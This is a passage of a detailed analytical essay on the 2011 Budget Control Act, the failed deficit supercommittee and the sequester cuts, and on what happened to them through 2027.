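Automatic tax increases would have threatened what Republicans valued most. CBPP reports that the administration asked for such a penalty in all three rounds of the 2011 talks, from Biden's group to the final weekend. Republicans refused each time. To give both parties a reason to reach a deal, negotiators instead borrowed the equal split of cuts between defence and domestic spending from the 1985 law. A senior White House official later called the sequester an option that "we were forced to take because the Republicans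 would not do tax increases", as quoted in Media Matters' *Fox Ignores Obama's Long-Standing Offer To Avert Sequestration With Revenue And Cuts* (2013).

It is unclear whether a law with a tax trigger could have passed. In the House, 174 Republicans voted for the Budget Control Act and 66 against, according to IDFA (2011), a dairy-industry association. Half of the voting Democrats opposed the Act. If a tax trigger had won them over, 26 Republican votes would have been enough to pass it. Some of those Democrats would surely have switched, since the lack of revenue was one of their main complaints. Jay Carney told reporters at the White House that close to 20 Republican senators had endorsed the ideas behind the Gang of Six plan, which included $2 trillion in revenue.

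The votes may have existed, but Boehner controlled what reached the House floor, and he had just struggled to pass his own bill, which had no tax increases. He would have had to bring up a bill that most of his party opposed, with a debt default days away and Democrats under as much pressure as he was to accept whatever could pass. He seems unlikely to have done that when a spending-only trigger was available.

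A tax trigger would also have needed careful design. Suppose that automatic tax increases add 6 to Republicans' loss from failure. A bloc that would have lost 4 from the spending cuts alone then loses 10 and accepts the deal. But Democrats might welcome higher taxes on the rich. If they gain 3 from them, their loss from failure falls from 10 to 7, which is still just enough for them to accept the deal. If the taxes replace half of the domestic cuts instead of adding to them, Democrats lose only 2 and refuse the deal.

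The closest thing to a tax trigger was the scheduled expiration of the Bush tax cuts. Bornstein treats the expiration as part of the sequester, but it came from separate legislation, so Congress could make most of the tax cuts permanent in January 2013 without settling the spending cuts. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, in *How Obama's Politics Led to Sequestration*, argues that Obama gave up his leverage over revenue when he agreed to make them permanent. By March, Republicans could let the sequester begin without risking a tax increase. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sequestration was never about fiscal responsibility* cites reports that some Republicans had concluded that letting it begin was the best way to avoid a tax increase.

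### If the cuts suited Republicans, why did their leaders condemn them?

Leaders of both parties said the cuts would do serious harm. In his State of the Union address in February 2013, Obama warned that they would damage military readiness and cost hundreds of thousands of jobs. Senator Marco Rubio called the military cuts "devastating" in the official Republican reply that night. Boehner condemned them too. If the people who led the negotiations disliked the cuts this much, it should not have mattered that a few libertarians were enthusiastic about them.

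The objection weakens the claim that Republicans as a party wanted the sequester, but it does much less damage to the claim that they preferred it to a tax increase. Members can sincerely believe that the cuts are harmful and still refuse a deal they consider worse. PBS's *Sequester kicking in after failure to communicate* reports that even Obama, on the day the cuts began, said they were "not going to be an apocalypse". John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, pointed out that defence spending would still grow by about 20 percent over the following decade.

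Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate. Obama was asking for new revenue to replace the cuts, and Republicans were calling them "the president's sequester". *U.S. defense cuts an ax is needed not a scalpel* (2013), an opinion column in The Japan Times, accused the Pentagon of threatening deliberately unpopular cuts to protect its budget.

A bill to repeal the sequester is a better guide to the parties' preferences than their speeches. Dorf on Law's *What's Next in the Budget Wars* (2013) discusses a bill from John Conyers, a Democratic congressman, that would have cancelled the cuts without replacing them. Democrats would have saved their programmes, and Republicans would have saved the defence budget without raising taxes, but nobody expected it to pass. Republican leaders wanted different cuts, but they evidently preferred these to none and would not accept higher taxes to remove them.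 Two weeks before the sequester began, McConnell, who had negotiated it with Biden, said he was "not interested in an eleventh-hour negotiation".

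## The view that no deal could win both parties

A penalty can only force a deal that both sides could accept under pressure, and Thurber doubted that the committee had such a deal available. Mainstream Democrats wanted higher taxes on high incomes to pay for a safety net. Most Republicans wanted a smaller government and no new taxes. He saw little chance that twelve politicians could agree, or win their parties' votes if they did. On this view, the timing and design of the automatic cuts hardly mattered.

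The debt-limit standoff gives the view some support, since even the threat of default had led the parties only to postpone their dispute over taxes and benefits.

### The tax pledge and the Democrats' condition

All six Republicans on the committee had signed a pledge from Americans for Tax Reform, a lobbying group. Signers promise to oppose higher income-tax rates and any reduction in tax breaks that isn't fully offset by lower rates. Toomey's plan didn't raise rates, but it violated the second promise because it would have raised more revenue by reducing tax breaks than it gave up by lowering rates. Thurber writes that other Republicans who had signed the pledge found the offer untenable, and that anyone in the party who hinted at accepting more revenue was "barraged with friendly fire".

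Thurber judged that Democrats would never have cut Medicare and Medicaid without significant movement on taxes, but might reluctantly have done so in exchange for revenue if Obama had given them enough political cover. Democrats became less willing to take on their own supporters as the 2012 election approached. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, spent large sums fighting cuts to the programmes its members used, as did health-care organisations and unions.

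Democrats were therefore willing, in principle, to accept benefit cuts in exchange for tax increases, while the pledge committed Republicans to refuse that trade however large the cuts. Toomey's offer suggests that the commitment was not absolute.

### How far apart the members were

In The Monkey Cage's *Mapping the Super Committee* (2011), a blog post, the political scientist Sarah Binder found nobody in the ideological middle of the committee. The gap between its Democrats and Republicans was as wide as the gap between the parties in Congress. She used a version of DW-NOMINATE, the best-known method of estimating where legislators stand from their recorded votes. It places people who usually vote together close to each other on a left-right scale. Her version puts the House and Senate on one scale by using the 636 people in congressional history who had served in both.

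Masket (2011) reached a similar conclusion from different scores in *The Supercommittee's ideal points*. Three members from each party stood to the left of their party's average and three to the right, so the leaders had picked a group representative of Congress rather than twelve extremists. Such a group, he wrote, "should agree on approximately nothing". The same scores placed the co-chairs further from the center than most members, with Murray roughly the ninth most liberal senator and Hensarling roughly the sixth most conservative representative, although The Monkey Cage's *Where the Super Committee's Members Stand* (2011) warned readers not to trust the exact ranks.

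Binder guessed that any majority on the committee would leave out its most liberal members, Becerra and Clyburn, and its most conservative, Toomey and Hensarling. She seems to have been right about Becerra and Clyburn, who reportedly refused to back the Democrats' October offer. But Toomey later made the Republicans' largest offer of new tax revenue. Masket had cautioned that scores based on every kind of vote are of little use in predicting how someone will vote on taxes, and of no use in predicting how that person negotiates.

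Julio Suarez, a reader of Binder's post, repeated her exercise and reported that the Gang of Six was more polarised than the supercommittee. Yet the Gang had agreed on a plan with about $2 trillion in new revenue, so a few people with very different voting records can evidently reach a deal. Congress never took up the plan, however, so the harder task may have been getting the parties to accept a deal.

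### Members their leaders could trust

Binder expected the members' own views on policy to count, but only within limits their leaders would accept. "Mavericks need not have applied!" she said in *Web Chat*, an online question session held a week after the committee first met. Her Brookings Institution colleague Haskins went further in a *Web Chat* session two days after the committee gave up, saying that the leaders had appointed people for their loyalty to party positions. He argued that Republicans who wanted a deal would have chosen someone like Senator Tom Coburn, and Democrats would have chosen Mark Warner.

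The members' records fit this account. Besides the four who had voted against the Bowles-Simpson plan, Kyl, Clyburn and Van Hollen had taken part in Biden's failed talks, according to The Washington Times (2011). At least seven of the twelve had therefore already been through a failed negotiation on the same subject. "These people must be sick of each other," said Robert Bixby of the Concord Coalition. The leaders chose nobody from the Gang of Six.

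But a vote against Bowles-Simpson doesn't prove that a member would reject every other plan. A Democrat could oppose it for its benefit cuts and a Republican for its taxes. Bixby himself named Camp, Baucus, Portman and Kerry as possible deal makers. All four were in Baucus's office on 7 November, when the talks came closest to a deal.

Appointing loyal party members also had an advantage, because Republicans in Congress would have found a tax increase easier to accept from Kyl or Toomey than from a senator already known for compromise. If the leaders had appointed Coburn and Warner, the committee might well have approved a plan that the House then voted down. Even that would have made a difference, because the guaranteed vote would have forced legislators to take a public position on a specific bill.

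### When accepting a deal costs a member more than the deal does

The comparison between a deal and failure has so far treated each party as a single bargainer, but individual legislators have their own worries. In *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, a report for the American Political Science Association edited by Mansbridge and Martin (2013), Binder and Frances Lee explain why a member may turn down a deal that he or she prefers to nothing. Members depend on activists and donors, who often have little idea of what Congress can pass. When a member comes home with half of what these supporters wanted, hardliners can tell them that a tougher negotiator would have got the rest. The member may then face a primary challenger.

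In the base case the deal costs each bloc 6 and the penalty costs it 10. Suppose that accepting the deal also costs a member 7 in punishment by his or her own party. For that member the deal is now worth

−6 − 7 = −13

and failure is still worth −10, so the member refuses. The cuts are as certain and as painful as before.

In *How Arms Controllers Would Reach a Budget Agreement*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Butler (2012) makes the same point without numbers. He argues that failure has to be far worse for each party than giving up its main negotiating position. He concludes that the automatic cuts were not bad enough, because the two sides left the talks. This conclusion is hasty, because Butler also believes that the negotiators expected the cuts never to happen, and this alone could have made them leave.

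The example also does not quite support the claim that the penalty hardly mattered. If Congress had doubled the cuts, the member would have lost 20 if the talks failed, and the deal would again have been the better choice. The penalty is irrelevant only if the political punishment for accepting the deal is much larger. A member who values a political career at 25, and expects to lose it over a tax vote, would refuse the deal even with the cuts doubled.

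Something similar happened in December 2012, when all the Bush tax cuts were about to expire. Boehner proposed making them permanent for everyone with taxable income below $1 million. Binder and Lee point out that, for anyone who wanted low taxes, this was far better than letting all the cuts lapse. A group of House Republicans still refused to vote for a bill that allowed anybody's taxes to rise, and Boehner had to give up the plan. Their refusal hurt them less than it might have, because the White House and Senate leaders then made a deal without Boehner.

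In November 2011 the Pew Research Center asked people who had heard of the supercommittee whether lawmakers who shared their views should compromise, and majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents said yes. Support weakened when pollsters asked about specific concessions. In a CNN poll reported by MercoPress (*CNN poll shows same partisan divide on federal budget deficit cuts*, 2011), 59 percent of Republicans opposed tax increases and 57 percent of Democrats opposed spending cuts. A member who made a deal could therefore expect voters to approve of compromise in general but be angry about the terms.

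### What the leaders could have done

Party leaders can make a deal easier for members to accept, or compensate them for accepting it. The political scientists Regina Smyth and William Bianco thought this would decide the committee's outcome. *On Potential Deals in the Super-Committee* (Sides 2011), published on 8 November, includes an excerpt from their analysis. They used legislators' voting scores to work out which outcomes a majority in each chamber might settle on. They found that the committee could have produced many different deals, but only two kinds had a plausible chance of passing.

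In one scenario, House Republican leaders feared that voters would blame their party for a failure, so they moved towards moderate Democrats in the Senate. In the other, politicians worried little about blame, and the prospect of the automatic cuts forced Democrats to give House Republicans most of what they wanted. Even a deal with strong support from both parties on the committee would have needed votes from legislators who opposed it on its merits. To get those votes, leaders would have had to offer "side payments", or favours other than policy changes.

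Under the guaranteed vote, leaders could not amend or delay the committee's bill to build a majority. Thurber cites Smyth and Bianco as saying that these rules left party leaders with little influence. But in the passage he quotes, they add that a deal would in practice need the leaders' support in at least one chamber. Leaders could still find persuadable members and promise them committee seats, campaign money or joint appearances. Members could also have cited a leader's endorsement to angry constituents. In the excerpt that Sides published, Smyth and Bianco conclude that the process put leaders "at the center of negotiations from beginning to end".

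In the example, a side payment worth 4 reduces the member's loss from the deal from 13 to 9, and the member accepts. An endorsement that cuts the punishment from 7 to 3 has the same effect. If Smyth and Bianco were right, a deal could have won over both parties, provided that the leaders were willing to offer members enough to accept it.

Few of them looked prepared to in public. Obama released his own package of taxes and cuts but did not push it hard, and he was out of the country as the talks neared their end. Thurber offers four readings of the leaders' silence:

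- They thought the committee would do best if left alone.
- They pressed for a deal in private and failed.
- They did not care about a deal, or did not want one.
- They expected to gain in the 2012 election by blaming the other party.

Thurber does not choose among these explanations. By the last week, Boehner's and Reid's offices were handling the offers themselves, which is evidence against the idea that the leaders stayed out of the way. It fits better with private pressure, although a leader can also pass along an offer just to be able to say he made one. Haskins guessed that Obama kept his distance for electoral reasons, because higher taxes and Medicare cuts would have hurt him in 2012 and many people had expected the committee to fail from the start.

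### Whom the public blamed

Smyth and Bianco's more bipartisan deal depended on Republicans expecting most of the blame if the committee failed. The polls gave them only moderate reason to expect that. The table shows four national polls from *Budget, Taxes, Economic Policy*, a compilation of survey results. In the first three, pollsters asked about a failure that had not yet happened.

| Poll | Dates in November 2011 | Blamed Republicans | Blamed Democrats | Blamed both | Was "both" on the list of answers? |
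|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/ORC | 11–13 | 42% | 32% | 19% | No, but some people volunteered it |
| Quinnipiac | 14–20 | 44% | 38%, including Obama | Not reported | No |
| National Journal | 17–20 | 19% | 18%, including 10% for Obama | 54% | Yes |
| Gallup | 21 | 24% | 15% | 55% | Yes |

Much of the difference between 19 percent and 55 percent probably comes from the wording. Gallup and National Journal offered shared blame as an answer, and more than half of respondents chose it. When pollsters made people choose a side, more blamed the Republicans, but by a modest margin. Talking Points Memo's *Quinnipiac* noted that this margin fell in Quinnipiac's polls from ten points in late October to six in mid-November.

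Gallup's *Americans Blame Both Sides of "Supercommittee" for Failure* (2011) concluded that the failure might not hurt one party much more than the other politically. Approval of Congress was already at a record low, and almost half of Americans were not following the story closely. The 20 percent who followed it very closely were harder on Republicans and as likely to blame them alone as to blame both sides.

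Shared blame puts little pressure on either party because each is competing mainly with the other. If Republicans and Democrats each lose five points over a failure, neither gains ground and neither has a reason to give way. Republicans fall behind if they alone lose five points, and a concession on taxes then starts to look more acceptable to them.

Voters who blame a party may not blame its individual members at all. Binder and Lee argue that legislators answer to voters for how they vote and hardly at all for what Congress produces, because one vote rarely decides an outcome. The committee never approved a bill, so most members of Congress had no vote to defend. The party-punishment example therefore seems to overstate the penalty's force. A member personally bears the 7 for accepting a deal, but shares the blame that makes up part of the 10 with everyone else in Congress.

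### Whether the later deals were the same kind of deal

Congress passed a major tax law in January 2013 and a bipartisan budget that December, which is odd if no deal could win both parties. But neither was the bargain that the supercommittee had failed to reach. The Bush tax cuts were expiring anyway, so in January Republicans could vote to keep most of them without creating a new tax increase, and Democrats did not have to cut Medicare or Social Security in return. Binder and Lee think the deadline worked because neither party wanted to be blamed for higher taxes on the middle class. The December budget reversed only a small part of the automatic cuts and did not settle the main dispute over taxes and benefits.

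These deals are therefore poor evidence that a large trade of taxes for benefits was available in 2011, though they are better evidence against the broader claim that the parties could agree on nothing. The supercommittee could also have settled for a small package, but the Republicans' $643 billion offer failed even though it avoided the hardest subjects. Two years later, with the election over and the cuts in force, largely the same parties reached a smaller agreement. This suggests that timing had prevented at least a modest deal.

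### What polarised parties can trade

Negotiation scholars call the set of outcomes that both sides prefer to walking away a "zone of possible agreement". The base case has such a zone, but if every member faces a punishment of 7, the original deal falls outside it. Mansbridge and Martin's task force recommends helping negotiators find an agreement through measures such as private talks, repeated dealings between the same people, neutral experts and a penalty for failure. It limits this advice to cases in which both sides could gain from a deal.

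The supercommittee had a version of everything on that list, although its private talks sometimes leaked. Its failure despite these advantages is some evidence that the range of deals both parties would accept was small.

Negotiators can sometimes widen the range of deals both sides would accept by adding issues that matter more to one side than to the other. Binder and Lee describe how Tom Bliley, a conservative Republican, and Henry Waxman, a liberal Democrat, ended a long dispute over pesticides in 1996. Bliley mainly wanted to repeal a strict rule on cancer-causing chemicals in processed food. Waxman was more worried about raw food, where regulation was weaker. They agreed on a single safety standard for both, and the House passed the bill unanimously.

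The supercommittee could in theory have made trades like this, but Smyth and Bianco doubted that the trades would help. Legislators disagreed mostly about the size and scope of government, and leaders could offer little on other issues to win votes. Taxes and benefits were also poorly suited to trading against each other, since each party cared intensely about both.

Butler saw promise in one exchange, lower retirement benefits for the rich. Conservatives who wanted a smaller government and progressives who wanted public money to go to people in need could both support it. Many on the left feared that Medicare and Social Security would lose public support if wealthier people got less from them, and Butler advised conservatives to address that fear first. Kerry's idea of charging wealthier patients higher Medicare premiums was a small step toward such an exchange.

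## The view that the cuts worked as a fallback budget, and the record since 2013

Louk and Gamage judge the sequester by what it did once the parties failed to agree, which matters a good deal if the parties could agree on very little. They accept that it failed as a threat and think the committee's failure was predictable. But they argue that the cuts were still useful because they gave Congress a known budget to fall back on and bargain from.

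### A default to bargain from

When Congress fails to pass most kinds of bill, existing law stays in force, but annual appropriations expire, and if nothing replaces them, much of the government closes. Louk and Gamage argue that this favours whichever side minds a shutdown less, since that side can threaten to walk away. They would prefer a default budget that takes effect automatically and lasts until legislators agree on a new one. A few states already have something close to this.

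Louk and Gamage count the sequester as a partial default budget. From 2013, both parties knew roughly what the spending limits would be if talks failed, and they could live with those limits even though they disliked them. In December 2013, Congress used the sequester's levels as the starting point for a bipartisan budget deal. Louk and Gamage don't expect Congress to leave a default budget running for long, because members want to claim credit for new budgets, and the voters and interest groups who lose money under the automatic one will press for a replacement.

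The sequester was only a partial fallback budget. It set a default limit on how much agencies could spend, but Congress still had to pass appropriations to keep the government open. In October 2013, seven months after the cuts began, Congress failed to do so and the government shut down.

Brookings' *Sequestration, Political Settlement, and Effective Government*, written while Congress was trying to avoid that shutdown, makes a different objection. It argues that anyone who thought the cuts were now a settled part of the law was fooling themselves, because Congress would bargain over them every budget season. That uncertainty harms agencies in ways the budget doesn't show. They have contracts they must honour, and some programmes cannot survive a sudden cut of about 8 percent. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the constant adjustments left administrators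 "treading water".

The forecast of constant bargaining was correct. Congress changed the spending limits for every year from 2013 to 2021 (Lynch and Driessen, 2022, *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits*). Louk and Gamage would see this as the default working as intended, since legislators kept negotiating from it. But the sequester was much better as a starting point for Congress than as a budget that agencies could plan around.

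### The debt default that did not happen

The Budget Control Act was also meant to end the debt-limit crisis of 2011, a more urgent purpose than deficit reduction. *The Big Bad Sequester Wolf* (2015), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, credits the Act with ending the crisis, and the Treasury did keep paying its bills.

Republicans who wanted savings to match the new borrowing could vote for the whole debt-limit increase in August 2011 partly because the automatic cuts would produce savings even if the committee failed.

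To work as a fallback budget, the cuts had to look like real savings, but they did not have to frighten lawmakers into a deal. If Stith was right that harsher cuts invite repeal, a milder penalty might have been a more credible promise of savings while putting less pressure on lawmakers to agree.

After the Act, Congress continued to use the debt limit as a threat, and there were more standoffs up to 2023. Diamond and Engebretson (2023), in *Reflecting on the Budget Control Act of 2011 and Its Relevance Now*, note that since 2013 Congress has often suspended the limit for a period instead of raising it by a fixed amount.

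### Two months' delay and $85 billion

On 2 January 2013, the day the cuts were due to start, Obama signed the law that settled the dispute over the Bush tax cuts. It also postponed the sequester to 1 March and reduced the first year's cut by $24 billion, from $109.3 billion to $85.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026). Congress paid for the change by lowering the spending caps and changing the rules on retirement accounts to raise revenue.

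The parties did trade spending cuts for revenue to avoid part of the sequester, which the committee had failed to do. But the trade was tiny and delayed the cuts by only two months, so it only weakly supports the view that a closer deadline would have produced a deal.

The cuts fell mostly on programmes that Congress funds each year. The Office of Management and Budget estimated the mandatory cuts for 2013 at $16.8 billion, including $11.4 billion from Medicare and a few other health programmes. The remaining cuts, about $68.5 billion or four-fifths of the total, were to discretionary spending. In its report ordering the cuts, the office called them "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that nobody had intended to use.

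The Government Accountability Office surveyed 23 agencies about that first year. Seven of them put a total of more than 770,000 employees on unpaid leave for one to seven days. Most cut back on hiring, training and travel, or delayed contracts and grants. Agencies also limited the effects of the cuts, for instance by using money left over from earlier years or moving money between accounts. Many of those methods would not have worked for long, so the first year probably made the cuts look easier to live with than they were.

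The damage to the wider economy was larger but harder to see. In February 2013, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cuts would reduce economic growth that year by about 0.6 percentage points and leave about 750,000 fewer jobs at year's end. In July it estimated that cancelling the cuts from August would raise output by 0.7 percent and employment by 900,000 in the third quarter of 2014, with a range of 300,000 to 1.6 million for the jobs figure. The office also warned that the extra borrowing would eventually reduce output unless Congress offset it.

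Even at the low end, these are substantial losses. But the figures are estimates from an economic model, and hardly anyone who failed to find a job in 2013 could have known that the sequester was the reason. People who cannot trace a loss to the cuts are unlikely to call their representative about it.

### The week the controllers went home

People could trace flight delays to the cuts. The Federal Aviation Administration began putting air-traffic controllers on unpaid leave on 21 April 2013, and passengers were soon waiting on runways. The Senate passed the Reducing Flight Delays Act on 25 April without a recorded vote, and the House passed it the next day by 361 votes to 41. The act let the government move up to $253 million from airport construction grants to keep the controllers at work.

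Congress had failed for nearly two years to replace the cuts, but it took less than a week to exempt air traffic controllers, whose absence inconvenienced airline passengers, including members of Congress. It passed no similar bill for the children who lost places in preschool programmes.

This episode is the clearest support for the view that the penalty was too easy to undo. Neither party had to give up anything it valued to fund the fix, since the money came from another part of the same agency. Each such fix also makes the next deal less likely, because the people with the most influence are no longer hurt by the cuts. By agreeing to this one, Democrats gave up the leverage they had from the cuts' most visible damage and got nothing for domestic programmes in return.

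The episode also complicates the earlier arithmetic, in which a bloc either escapes the penalty or suffers all of it. Suppose a bloc loses 10 from the cuts, and 5 of this comes from complaints by well-organised groups. If Congress gives relief only to those groups, the bloc's loss falls to 5, and it no longer prefers a deal in which it would lose 6. The threat then fails even though most of the cuts are still in force.

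### Four deals to raise the limits

Congress raised the annual spending caps in four budget acts, each covering two years. The table takes the increases from the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). The savings are the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for the changes to the mandatory cuts, which all four acts extended.

| Act | Years | Defence limits | Domestic limits | Total increase | What Congress offered in return |
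|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2014–15 | +$31 billion | +$31 billion | $63 billion | Mandatory cuts extended from 2021 to 2023 ($28 billion); higher aviation security fees; smaller pension increases for younger military retirees |
| November 2015 | 2016–17 | +$40 billion | +$40 billion | $80 billion | Mandatory cuts extended to 2025 ($14 billion); lower Medicare payments; stricter compliance measures |
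| February 2018 | 2018–19 | +$165 billion | +$131 billion | $296 billion | Mandatory cuts extended to 2027 ($35 billion) |
| August 2019 | 2020–21 | +$171 billion | +$150 billion | $321 billion | Mandatory cuts extended to 2029 ($39 billion) |

Patty Murray, who had co-chaired the supercommittee, and Paul Ryan, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, negotiated the first deal. Murray's success in 2013 counts against the idea that the supercommittee failed because party leaders had chosen people who would never compromise, although her task was much easier the second time.

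The supercommittee was supposed to trade tax increases for benefit cuts. The penalty for failure did eventually lead to bipartisan deals, but they were mainly about reducing the automatic cuts. Suppose the automatic cuts are in force and each bloc loses 10 from them. A deal would reduce that loss by 4 in return for a concession that each bloc counts as a loss of 1. Each bloc then ends up with −10 + 4 − 1 = −7, which is better than −10, so both accept, and neither has to vote for higher income taxes or a later retirement age.

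This record fits the default-budget view quite well, since the parties bargained from a known starting point and improved on it four times. The record also fits Thurber's view that no large deal was available, because none of the four acts traded higher income taxes for lower Medicare and Social Security spending.

The increases in 2013 and 2015 were equal because a bill to raise the limits usually needed 60 votes in the Senate, and some members insisted that defence and domestic programmes get the same amount, a condition that became known as the parity principle. Republicans who wanted more money for defence therefore had to accept more domestic spending. Those who had talked in 2011 about rearranging the defence cuts were right that they would get relief, but it came with this condition.

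The principle weakened over time. In 2018 the increases for defence and domestic programmes were equal only when measured from the original 2011 limits; defence got more when they were measured from the limits then in force. In 2019 they were not equal by any definition. Republicans also conceded more for defence in these deals than would be expected if they could accept the penalty. In 2018, when they controlled both chambers and the presidency, they accepted $131 billion for domestic programmes in a deal that gave defence $165 billion. This is good evidence of how much the party valued defence in 2018, but much weaker evidence for 2011, before the hawks had regained their influence.

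### Paying for it later

Congress kept extending the mandatory cuts because doing so let it spend money now and count savings that were years away. The December 2013 act added $62 billion to spending and saved $85 billion in other ways over ten years, so on paper it reduced the deficit by $23 billion. But National Review pointed out that $47 billion of the savings would come in 2022 and 2023, after the period the Budget Control Act originally covered. Through 2021, the act increased deficits by about $24 billion.

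The offsets also became thinner. In 2013, the extension of the mandatory cuts was expected to save about 45 cents for each dollar that Congress added to the limits. By 2015 this had fallen to 18 cents, and in 2018 and 2019 it was 12. (Other measures covered part of the difference, and the comparison is rough because agencies do not spend all of their new authority at once.)

Two months after the 2013 deal, Congress reversed its reduction in pension increases for people who had already joined the military. Once again an organised group had won quick relief, and this time the same law helped pay for it by extending the sequester of mandatory spending by another year, to 2024.

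In April 2014, Congress changed the Medicare cut planned for 2024 from 2 percent all year to 4 percent for six months and nothing for the next six. The total cut over the twelve months would be about the same. But each year's Medicare cut runs from April to the following March, while the fiscal year ends in September, so the change moved the whole cut into the last fiscal year of the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year estimate. On paper, this saved $4.9 billion. In 2015, Congress put the 2024 cut back to 2 percent and made the same change to the 2025 cut. It did this again in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, each time choosing a later year and undoing the previous change before the larger cut could take effect.

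At least some of the later savings were real. The mandatory cuts continued after 2021, and the Office of Management and Budget's estimates for 2022 to 2027 add up to $182 billion. Legislators found the 2 percent cut to Medicare payments a reliable source of money, even though they had designed it to be unacceptable.

### How war funding escaped the limits

Congress could also spend more without changing the limits, because they did not apply to emergency spending or to war funding, formally called "overseas contingency operations". The law did not define what counted as war funding or cap the amount.

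By March 2019, Congress had provided $723 billion in war funding and $180 billion in emergency funding outside the limits, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Roundup* (2019). The war funding came to about $90 billion a year, while the automatic cuts were supposed to take a little under $55 billion a year from defence.

Most of this was probably not evasion, since the United States was at war throughout the period and had funded its wars separately before 2011. Diamond and Engebretson find that war funding fell from $126.5 billion in 2012 to $72.5 billion in 2015, when tight caps should have created a strong temptation to relabel ordinary costs as war costs. It then rose to $103.4 billion in 2017 before falling again.

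The President made the clearest attempt to evade the defence limits in his budget proposal for 2020. He requested $165 billion in war funding, more than twice the previous year's amount, and openly described the increase as a way to make up for those limits. Fiscal conservatives objected, and the August 2019 deal instead raised the ordinary defence limit and set a target of about $80 billion in war funding for 2020.

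The exemption still weakened the threat to Republicans in 2011, even if the Pentagon used it less than it might have. Members who worried about the defence cuts knew there was a way around them without repeal or a concession on taxes. Domestic programmes had fewer such options. In 2016 Congress exempted some money for medical research, drug regulation and the opioid crisis from the spending limits, but the amounts were modest.

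### How much of the $1.2 trillion Congress saved

The automatic cuts were supposed to save $984 billion between 2013 and 2021, excluding interest. One way to estimate how much of the planned saving on discretionary spending remained is to compare three sets of spending limits in the Congressional Research Service's figures: the original limits of August 2011, the lower limits after the committee failed, and the final limits after all the later deals. The gap between the first two sets is the planned saving, and the gap between the first and the third is what remained of it.

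The Office of Management and Budget's annual estimates of the cuts to mandatory spending add up to $171 billion. These estimates do not account for Congress's suspension of the Medicare cut from May 2020 to March 2022 because of the pandemic. Excluding the suspended months lowers the total by about $30 billion.

| | Planned saving | Saving that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary limits, 2013–17 | $465 billion | $274 billion |
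| Discretionary limits, 2018–21 | $357 billion | −$260 billion |
| Mandatory cuts, 2013–21 | $171 billion | about $141 billion |
| Total | $993 billion | about $155 billion |

By this estimate, Congress kept about 16 percent of the planned savings. The figure for 2013 may be too low. The table of limits implies a discretionary cut of $45 billion that year, but subtracting the mandatory cuts from the $85.3 billion total gives $68.5 billion, which would raise the share to about 18 percent. Adding interest savings in the proportion the Act assumed brings the total to between $190 billion and $220 billion of the $1.2 trillion.

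The estimate has other weaknesses. It measures how much agencies were allowed to spend, but they spend some of that money later or never. It leaves out the mandatory cuts after 2021, because Congress used those to pay for higher limits. It also assumes that without the sequester, Congress would have spent up to the original limits. If Congress would have broken those limits sooner, the cuts saved more than the table shows.

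For five years the cuts were fairly effective, and nearly 60 percent of the planned discretionary savings survived. Then the deals of 2018 and 2019 raised the limits enough to erase almost all of the savings. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Deal Would Bust Original BCA Caps* described the 2018 deal as equivalent to repealing the sequester for two years and adding another $115 billion.

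This helps explain why verdicts on the law differ so much. Diamond and Engebretson call it "a colossal failure as a tool for controlling spending". The Fiscal Times' *Was the Budget Control Act a ‘Colossal Failure’?* (2019) quotes a budget specialist, Cohn, who thought it had been "very effective", at least at first. Cohn pointed out that even after the large increases, discretionary spending in 2019 had only returned to its 2010 level, adjusted for inflation. Both verdicts are defensible, depending on whether one judges the law by 2015 or 2021.

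Total federal spending did fall relative to the economy, from an average of 23.7 percent of gross domestic product in 2009 to 2011 to 20.7 percent in 2012 to 2019. Lynch and Driessen attribute the fall largely to the Act and to the end of the stimulus programmes that followed the financial crisis, without separating the two. But by December 2015, the laws passed since the Act had together added $1.5 trillion to projected deficits for 2012 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011 as Amended* (2015). The Act had been expected to save at least $2.1 trillion.

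These numbers mostly support the view that the penalty was too easy to undo. A member who guessed in November 2011 that most of the discretionary cuts would never happen would have been right over the full nine years but wrong about the first five, which matter a good deal to politicians seeking re-election. The figures cannot show whether anybody on the committee made that guess.

### What ended in 2021 and what continues

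The discretionary limits expired at the end of September 2021, and many members of both parties were glad to see them go. In *Good Riddance, Lawmakers Say in Last Deal to Avoid Sequestration*, Fitzpatrick quoted one reaction to the 2019 deal, "It's a burden off our shoulders," and reported that both Republicans and Democrats had called the limits arbitrary and damaging.

Spending caps returned within two years, when another debt-limit standoff ended in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. After adjustments, the limits for 2024 came to $886.3 billion for defence and $757.7 billion for other programmes. Congress kept within them, so no sequester was necessary, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The threat of automatic cuts has less to achieve under such caps than it did with the supercommittee, because Congress can avoid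 the cuts by passing ordinary spending bills of the agreed size, without reopening the argument about taxes and Medicare.

The mandatory cuts never stopped. Congress has extended them ten times, most recently in February 2026. Under the law as of May 2026, they continue through September 2032 for most affected programmes. Medicare's cut continues through the first five months of the 2033 order. Medicare orders take effect in April, so the last reduction would come in August 2033, almost twenty-two years after the supercommittee gave up.

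In April 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Sequestration Order for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which applied the next round of cuts from 1 October. The cuts are 8.3% for defence, 5.7% for most domestic programmes and 2% for Medicare. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Report to the Congress on the BBEDCA 251A Sequestration* (2026) estimates that they total $38.2 billion across 260 accounts.

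| Category, fiscal year 2027 | Spending open to cuts | Cut | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare and a few other health programmes | $1,369 billion | $27.4 billion | 72% |
| Other domestic programmes | $139 billion | $7.9 billion | 21% |
| Defence | $35 billion | $2.9 billion | 8% |

Defence originally bore half of the cuts. Only the cuts to mandatory spending remain, and defence bears 8 percent of those, nearly all from a single account for military pensions. Medicare bears almost three-quarters, even though the law limits its cut to 2 percent, because the programme is so large. The Medicare cuts reduce what the government pays hospitals, doctors and insurers. The remaining cuts as a whole no longer threaten the two parties equally, and no one is using them to force a deal.

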